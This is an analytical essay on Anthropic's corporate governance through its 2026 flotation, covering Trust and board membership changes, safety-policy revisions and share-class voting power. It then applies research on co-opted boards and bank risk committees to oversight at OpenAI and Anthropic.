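When Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect in February 2026, the Trust had three members and had probably elected three of the company's six directors. Over the next nine months the trustees gained and then lost a majority on the board, two people joined the Trust, and one trustee left to become an Anthropic executive. The company revised its policy four more times, and in November it sold shares to the public.

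| 2026 | Change | Trustees in office | Directors elected by the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Vas Narasimhan joins the board | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| May | Jay Kreps leaves the board | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| June or July | Ben Bernanke joins the Trust | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| August | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar leaves the Trust | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| October | Christopher Stubbs joins the Trust | 4 | 3 of 6 (on 7 October) |

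### The empty seat on the board

Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He was the fourth director the Trust elected, after Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. The inclusion of Liddell relies on loops, who used a process of elimination to identify him as the Trust's choice.

The trustees' majority lasted a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May and announced it on LinkedIn. He may have resigned because of a conflict of interest, but that is a guess by loops. The trustees still had not replaced him on 7 October.

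This vacancy could have decided a close vote. Suppose Dario Amodei had proposed weakening a safeguard, supported by his sister Daniela and by Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, and every director elected by the Trust had opposed him. With seven directors, his proposal would have failed by four votes to three. With six, the vote would have been tied, and as chief executive he could have broken the tie, if loops reads the certificate of incorporation correctly. The Trust's directors would then have needed Daniela's or Razavi's vote to stop him.

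Directors don't necessarily vote in blocs like this, and there is no sign that any vote in these months was close. Still, electing directors is the trustees' main power, and loops urged them to fill the seat. The trustees may have found it hard to recruit somebody, because a new director would have arrived in the middle of preparations for the flotation. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.

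### Two new trustees

Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in June or July. Fortune's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) gives July, while its *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives June. The difference matters because a new version of the safety policy took effect on 8 July, so Bernanke could have advised on it if he joined in June but not if he joined in mid-July.

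Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has seen institutions underestimate rare but severe losses. This experience is relevant to the estimates in Anthropic's Risk Reports. But he is an economist and would depend on others to judge the quality of the underlying tests.

Stubbs, whose appointment Fortune reported on 21 October, is closer to the technical work. He is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when models can give different answers to the same question. Safety tests have the same problem, since a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply when asked again. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence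 "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That habit would be useful in a trustee if he also applied it to Anthropic's own views.

The Trust still had no AI safety specialist to replace Paul Christiano. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, nevertheless describes the Trust as a body intended to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The trustees at the time came from global health, national security, economics and physics.

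Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who posts as thezvi, made a similar criticism in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), writing that the Trust still looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Judging by its members, he was right. The trustees' power to approve the external reviewers of Risk Reports partly makes up for this, because trustees who cannot judge a technical argument can insist on reviewers who can. But Anthropic does not have to commission an external review for every report.

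### Cuéllar's move into management

Cuéllar resigned in August after about seven months as a trustee. Anthropic announced that he would become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, responsible for policy and for relations with governments worldwide. He had recently stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment. The Trust was to choose his successor through its normal process, but it still had a vacancy in November.

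Jason Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust because of their work outside Anthropic. Cuéllar left to become one of the executives the Trust is supposed to check.

A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has something to lose by objecting, which can undermine the rule that trustees have no financial stake in the company. Executives also tend to receive stock, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic was preparing one of the largest flotations in history.

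Anthropic has not disclosed when it first discussed the job with Cuéllar, which makes his case harder to judge. All five versions of the policy from 3.0 to 3.4 took effect while he was a trustee. If the talks began after the last of them, in July, they can't have influenced his advice on any of them, but if they began in spring, he was advising on the safety rules of his possible future employer. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether he had stepped aside from any of the Trust's work during the talks.

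There is no evidence that Cuéllar was less critical as a trustee because he hoped for a job. His move may have some benefits, since he knows the trustees' concerns and can now raise them in meetings they do not attend. But he also knows what they said about management in private, and the remaining trustees might speak less openly if they expect a colleague to take a job at the company.

Cuéllar's move may do more harm as a precedent than in its own right, because future trustees and Anthropic's executives now know that executives can offer trustees an executive post. A waiting period of a year or two between serving on the Trust and taking a job at Anthropic would largely solve the problem. If the Trust had such a rule in 2026, it did not prevent Cuéllar from moving more or less directly.

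### Policy revisions after version 3.0

The four revisions after February gave the Trust the right to approve external reviewers and promised it regular briefings, so not all of them went in the direction that critics of version 3.0 had feared.

The July revision, version 3.4, most needed independent scrutiny because it excluded steady or slowing overall progress from the threshold for automated AI research. Three months later, Anthropic told investors how much it depended on such automation. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan in the registration statement is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

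Anthropic's directors were thus deciding how much automated research would count as dangerous at a company that considers this research essential to its survival. The July wording may still be sensible, because a threshold that a company could cross while its overall progress was slowing would be hard to interpret. But the change allows AI to do a large part of the research without triggering the stricter requirements, as long as the overall pace does not increase. Someone without an interest in the answer should have tested that reasoning.

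The board and the Trust were not in a strong position to do so. Kreps had left, so the directors elected by the Trust had no majority. No trustee was an AI specialist, and Bernanke had been in office for a few weeks at most. Anthropic has not published the directors' votes or the trustees' advice on any of these revisions. At most three versions of the new policy, those between the first version and version 3.4, took effect under a board with a Trust-elected majority.

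### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's registration statement was the first full official account of how the company would divide control after the flotation. It has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
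| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects four. However, the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, the trustees can fill only three seats, the same number as the founders, so whoever has the right to give it can deny the Trust a majority by withholding it. A three-three split would again favour the chief executive if the new charter preserves his tie-breaking vote.

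The flotation gave the founders control of another board seat. Before it, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Razavi, who was neither a manager nor a Trust appointee. The general vote, in which the founders have a majority, now decides that seat too. The board therefore no longer has a director elected by a third group when the founders and the trustees are in dispute.

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, with one vote each. Any four of them can therefore control the three seats.

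According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, new stock can't dilute it, and founders can keep their say even after giving away almost all of their ordinary shares, which matters because each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. They also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, which for now puts their total share of the general vote a few points above 50.1%.

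The Trust's power is more limited in everyday matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. Four such directors could presumably outvote the rest, but three could not. According to loops, Amodei could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, but a tied vote would still leave him in office.

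Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. Zinner reports that they must notify the board's nominating committee in advance when they choose a new trustee. This gives the company time to object privately, but not a veto. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls most of the board seats.

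### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders would largely run Anthropic while the Class F share lasts, and could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. On this reading, the trustees keep their majority only as long as the founders and employees, whom they are supposed to oversee, allow it.

Anthropic says the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors, and that the trustees are independent and have no financial interest in the company. It also defends the founders' power over the general vote, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

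The two accounts are compatible, because they concern different kinds of decision. In an ordinary election, the founders have no say over the Trust's seats, however large their share of the general vote. Zinner is right that the flotation added to their power without replacing the Trust's majority. Mowshowitz's claim is about changing the rules themselves, and there are several reasons to take it seriously:

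- Anthropic announced in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.
- The company created Class E stock, which has no economic value, so that employees could vote on a few specific matters. It would make little sense to do this for unimportant decisions, and changes to the Trust are an obvious candidate.
- It has also planned for the Class T share to disappear one day. KSL quotes its aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

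But the founders may find it difficult to use such a power. According to loops, who read the certificate of incorporation that applied before the flotation, turning Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes, so the trust agreement was the only way round the trustees. The founders also need the employees, so they can't abolish the Trust in a private meeting of seven people.

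How much protection the employees provide is hard to predict. Many understand the models better than any trustee, and some presumably joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety. But they also work for the founders and own stock whose value depends on the company's success. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This rule sensibly keeps rivals' staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also takes the vote away from a researcher who quits over safety and goes to another AI company. The remaining voters are therefore likely to be more loyal to management.

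*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* mainly objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. That objection still holds. The trustees have never publicly used their power against the founders' wishes, so nobody has had a reason to overrule them.

But Stein-Perlman's demand for the trust agreement, repeated by loops in early October 2026, is out of date. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement later that month. Lawyers and critics can now argue about the actual terms, which they could not do in the Trust's first three years.

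The founders' special position may end once enough of them leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once adopted this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, it would make it harder for public investors to replace all the directors they elect at once.

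### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust elected both from outside the company, so the committee is independent of management, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when it started.

Narasimhan probably has the more relevant background. Drug companies must test their products extensively and convince a regulator before selling them, so he is used to the possibility that a disappointing trial will stop a valuable product. Liddell's experience in corporate finance and the White House may help him judge political and financial risks. Neither is an AI specialist, so they would have to rely on staff or external reviewers to question technical evidence, whereas Zico Kolter and Christiano, on OpenAI's committee, can draw on their own research.

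A committee of two also cannot reach a majority if its members disagree. Its powers are unclear. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that its committee could halt a release, but Anthropic is not known to have made a comparable promise. The full board approves amendments to the safety policy, so the committee might only prepare the board's discussion.

Even so, the arrangement could be useful. The whole board also has to deal with a flotation, very large contracts and the company's growth, so it could easily give a revision of the safety policy little attention. Two directors with a specific duty to read the Risk Reports have less excuse for not reading them. There is no public evidence yet of what they have examined or whether they have contributed to any revision of the policy.

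### The flotation and the cost of delay

The governance structure stayed in place through the last weeks before the flotation. Financial Express reported that the revised prospectus kept the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's majority. The final version listed the same vacancy among the trustees. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, according to Zinner.

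The new investors have little power over the Trust. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold Class N stock, which has no general voting rights. So do the seven companies that bought shares in a private sale alongside the flotation, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Ordinary investors can vote, but the founders can outvote all of them combined.

Investors and suppliers have other ways to influence Anthropic, however. Five of the seven private buyers sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and Zinner describes contracts that determine when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that suppliers have used these rights to pressure Anthropic. But about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months of the end of September, and Rijo found that Google can tie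 $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A director who wanted to postpone a major model would have to consider whether the company could still meet its targets and pay its bills. The cash from the flotation may have made such a delay easier to afford.

The law gives directors some room to accept such costs. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have violated their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic could have weighed other interests as well. By the same logic, Anthropic's directors can delay a dangerous model even if this lowers the share price. The company warns investors that it may give up business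 opportunities for its mission.

Nothing forces them to do it, though. Experts told ABC News that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes expensive. She also wondered whether competition, such as from less restrictive Chinese models, would make companies reconsider their safeguards. If Anthropic relied heavily on its competitors' behaviour to justify a risky decision, it would need the Trust's approval.

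The flotation should make changes on the board easier to follow, because companies listed in the United States must report a director's resignation within days. Outsiders will no longer depend on a LinkedIn post to learn of one. The rule does not cover the trustees, who are not directors, so if another trustee leaves or takes a job at Anthropic, the public may still have to wait for the company to announce it.

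## Whether new members change oversight: evidence from corporate boards

Outsiders can see who joined and left the oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not what happened in the meetings. Researchers who study ordinary companies face the same problem, so they compare large numbers of boards using public results, such as whether a chief executive kept the job after a bad year or how much a bank lost in a crisis.

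### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Chief executives usually influence who gets nominated, so these directors may feel some loyalty to the chief executive. Co-option is the fraction of the board's directors who are co-opted, from 0 to 1.

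The study covers American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010, with about 18,000 yearly observations. The average board had roughly ten directors. By the usual definition, 69% of them were independent, but 47% had joined after the chief executive took office.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do worse than the market. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation (0.32) above its average, and it nearly disappeared on fully co-opted boards. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so the researchers used a rough approximation and counted every departure before age 60 as forced.

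They also found that pay was about 22% higher, and capital investment about 10% higher, at companies with fully co-opted boards than at those with no co-opted directors. The investment result was less reliable, because it was not statistically significant when they controlled for a company's industry instead of for the company itself.

The usual measure of board independence explained little about the strength of monitoring. Monitoring was associated with when independent directors arrived: it was weaker with those who joined after the chief executive and stronger with those already in place when the chief executive arrived. This is relevant to OpenAI's decision in September 2024 to remove all employees from its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which made the committee more independent by the usual measure.

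Co-opted directors also tend to be newer, so inexperience could explain why they monitor less. When Coles and colleagues added directors' average length of service to their calculations, the results for co-option stayed much the same. Length of service on its own had no effect on dismissals or investment, although pay was lower where directors had served longer. This suggests that being new matters less than who was in charge when a director arrived. But averages for whole boards are weak evidence about someone who has been in office for five weeks, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy.

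Later studies have applied the measure to other decisions. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* finds that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company take back executives' pay. The link is stronger when at least one co-opted director sits on the pay committee, so who sits on a committee can matter as well as who sits on the whole board. *The effect of co-opted directors on real earnings management* finds that companies with more co-opted directors more often change business decisions to improve reported profits.

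Co-option may also have advantages. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that it promotes innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. At an AI developer, a chief executive whose job is secure might take more risks with a dangerous model, or might find it easier to accept an expensive delay.

### Strong risk management at banks

Banks are a closer comparison, since their boards have to guard against rare and very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They gave each bank a yearly score based on six facts:

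- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average risk committee

The study's main measure of risk was a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks whose score before the financial crisis was one standard deviation higher had losses about 11% smaller on such days in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, losses were 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method.

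Only two of the six facts concern directors, and the other four describe the rank and pay of a member of staff, so the study is mostly evidence about the people who prepare the information a board sees. Banks with more finance experience on their boards also tended to have weaker risk management. The researchers suggest that banks treat board expertise and internal controls as substitutes, building up the controls when their directors lack expertise. If AI developers do the same, appointing an expert could reduce the pressure to give a committee its own staff.

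### Experts who went with more risk

After the financial crisis, many reformers argued that bank directors had known too little about finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, tested this on American banks with more than $1 billion in assets, using data on 193 to 322 banks in each year from 2003 to 2008. They counted independent directors as experts if they had worked in finance, managed investments professionally or taught a related subject at a university. Only about a quarter qualified.

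Banks with more experts took more risk before the crisis. Their shares did better in 2006 but worse from January 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 40% and a one standard deviation increase in expertise was associated with a further loss of about 5 percentage points. When the researchers controlled for real estate lending and other exposures, this difference was no longer significant in the full sample of banks, but it was still significant among the larger ones. Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with smaller capital buffers.

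*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2012), a later version of the paper, argues that the experts supported more risk because it seemed good for shareholders at the time. It rejects the explanation that reckless chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything. Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, also found that having financial experts on British bank boards was associated with higher risk, especially at large banks.

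At AI companies too, expertise probably helps directors pursue whatever goal they have. An expert who wants the company to beat its rivals may be better at finding arguments for a launch. Directors' duties therefore matter. OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety, while Anthropic's must also weigh shareholders' returns.

More recent research on risk committees supports this reading. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) compares banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily with banks that did so because the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required it. Risk did not fall at the banks that were required to set one up. Banks with voluntary committees had lower risk, particularly when the committees had more expertise in risk. Expertise was therefore associated with lower risk on voluntary committees responsible for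 monitoring it, but with higher risk across whole boards.

In interviews, Stulz and colleagues found that the committees actively monitored management rather than merely approving its proposals, although tasks required by regulators limited how much they could do. OpenAI created its committee voluntarily in 2024, but the committee's powers are also subject to commitments that two attorneys general obtained a year later.

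### Why these correlations may not show causes

A cautious company may choose cautious directors and also take fewer risks, even if the directors have no influence. A company's problems can also cause changes to its board, for example when a company in trouble replaces its directors. A simple comparison between companies can't distinguish these possibilities from an effect of better oversight.

A common remedy is to follow the same company over time, which removes the influence of anything about it that never changes. The studies of co-option and bank risk management both did this. The method does not help if a company becomes more cautious and then changes its directors and its behaviour together. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that such a shift probably explains part of their result and is very hard to separate from the effect of risk managers, although their further tests suggest it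 doesn't explain everything. They also found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, as one would expect if a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

A change imposed from outside is better evidence of cause. In 2002 the American stock exchanges began requiring a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. Coles and colleagues used this increase to estimate the effect of co-option. The result for investment was no longer statistically significant, but the results for pay and, weakly, for dismissals held up, so the causal evidence is strongest for how boards treat the chief executive personally.

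There was no comparable experiment at OpenAI or Anthropic. In November 2023 OpenAI replaced most of its board just as its chief executive, Sam Altman, returned in a stronger position. In September 2024 it announced at the same time that Altman was leaving its Safety and Security Committee and that the committee had the power to delay releases. With two companies and a handful of revisions, no statistical method could separate the effects of such changes.

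### From boards of ten to bodies of four or five

Replacing one member of a four-person body can change co-option by 0.25, which is most of a standard deviation in the S&P 1500 study. The published effects are averages over many boards, where the influences of unusually brave or passive directors partly cancel out. In a group of four, one such person can decide how the whole group works, so the averages don't show that one appointment to the SSC would make oversight half as strong.

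Vacancies also matter more on the five-seat Trust than on a larger corporate board. With two seats empty, a board of ten still has eight people to share the reading, while the Trust has three to cover biology, cybersecurity and automated AI research.

The outcomes also differ. Boards in these studies can dismiss chief executives and set their pay. Anthropic's trustees can do neither directly, and OpenAI's committee mainly reviews safety decisions. Bank losses are the most similar outcome, but researchers can measure a bank's share price every day and have no equivalent figure for an AI model's danger. The findings are therefore most useful for deciding what to check when someone joins: who chose them, what their duties are, and who provides their information.

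### Members at each large revision

The table applies these measures to the first Preparedness Framework and the three largest revisions since. Most dates come from the companies' announcements. Where only the month is certain, the count of days starts on the 15th, so it may be off by about two weeks. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021.

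| Framework version | Body | Seats filled | Vacancies | Members' days in office | Joined after the chief executive took office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta, 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's board | 3 | No fixed size known | 19, 19, more than five years | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Trust | 3 | 2 | 396 each | 3 of 3 (1.00) |
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's board | 4 | No fixed size known | 139 (Jay Kreps), others longer | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
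| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | SSC | 4 | No fixed size known | 250, 304, 322, 322 | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Trust | 3 | 2 | 34, 254, 893 | 3 of 3 (1.00) |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's board | 6 | No fixed size known | 11, 272, 636, others longer | 4 of 6 (0.67) |

In April 2025, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman had each served on the SSC for 322 days, Paul Nakasone for about 304 and Zico Kolter for 250, an average of about 300 days. No member was completely new to the committee, but all had served for less than a year.

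Co-option has to be measured from the dates when members joined OpenAI's board, because the committee was formed after Altman became chief executive and its own dates would make every member count as co-opted. Seligman, Nakasone and Kolter joined the board in 2024, and D'Angelo joined in 2018, the year before Altman took over. Three of the four members were therefore co-opted, a share of 0.75, well above the average of 0.47 in the S&P 1500 study. The result is the same if Altman's time in office is counted from his return in November 2023.

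Coles and colleagues also use a version of their measure that weights directors by length of service, on the assumption that influence grows with time. By April 2025 the three newer members had served a combined total of about 957 days on OpenAI's board, and D'Angelo had served roughly 2,500. The weighted figure is 957 ÷ 3,457, or about 0.28, slightly below the study's average of 0.31. Whether the committee looks unusually co-opted or quite ordinary therefore depends on how much influence one attributes to D'Angelo's long service.

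Even the unweighted figure may exaggerate Altman's influence. He was not a director when the board selected Seligman, though he had already returned as chief executive.

In February 2026, Neil Buddy Shah had served on the Trust for about 893 days, Richard Fontaine for 254 and Cuéllar for 34, counting from the announcement of his appointment. The total is 1,181 days, or about 394 per trustee. This average is almost the same as the 396 days for version 2.0, but in 2024 all three trustees had served since the beginning, while in 2026 Shah accounted for three-quarters of the total. If Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had stayed until the new policy took effect, all five seats would have been filled, and the average would have been about 593 days.

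Co-option can't be used to compare the Trust over time. Amodei was chief executive before the Trust existed, so the figure has always been 1.00, including when Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny were trustees. The measure also doesn't reflect that trustees, not the chief executive, elect new trustees.

Co-option is a misleading measure for Anthropic's board. If Dario and Daniela Amodei count as directors from the start, it rose from 0.50 to 0.67 between versions 2.0 and 3.0 because Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell joined. The Trust elected Hastings and probably also chose Liddell, so the rise does not suggest that the chief executive was gaining control, as it would in an ordinary company. A better measure would be the share of directors whom the Trust elected from outside the company, which rose from one in four to probably three in six.

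### What the counts leave out

The table cannot show what members said in private. Kolter testified that the SSC's questions alone have sometimes delayed a model. A trustee might similarly persuade Anthropic to drop a proposal before anyone writes it down. Such advice could be the most effective part of oversight, but it would not appear in a list of members or a published policy.

Staff are also missing, although they make up most of the bank risk score. Four part-time directors with their own analysts could easily do more than six without any. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can calculate a comparable score, because it would require details such as how the head of preparedness ranks among other executives and how often the committee meets.

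Members who serve the same number of days can also receive very different amounts of information. A director who served 300 days under OpenAI's beta framework would have received about ten monthly reports from the Preparedness team, but under version 2 that director might have to know what information to request.

A director's willingness to object is the hardest quality to predict. By these measures, two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 would have seemed unlikely to challenge him. Ilya Sutskever was an employee, and Helen Toner had joined the board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive.
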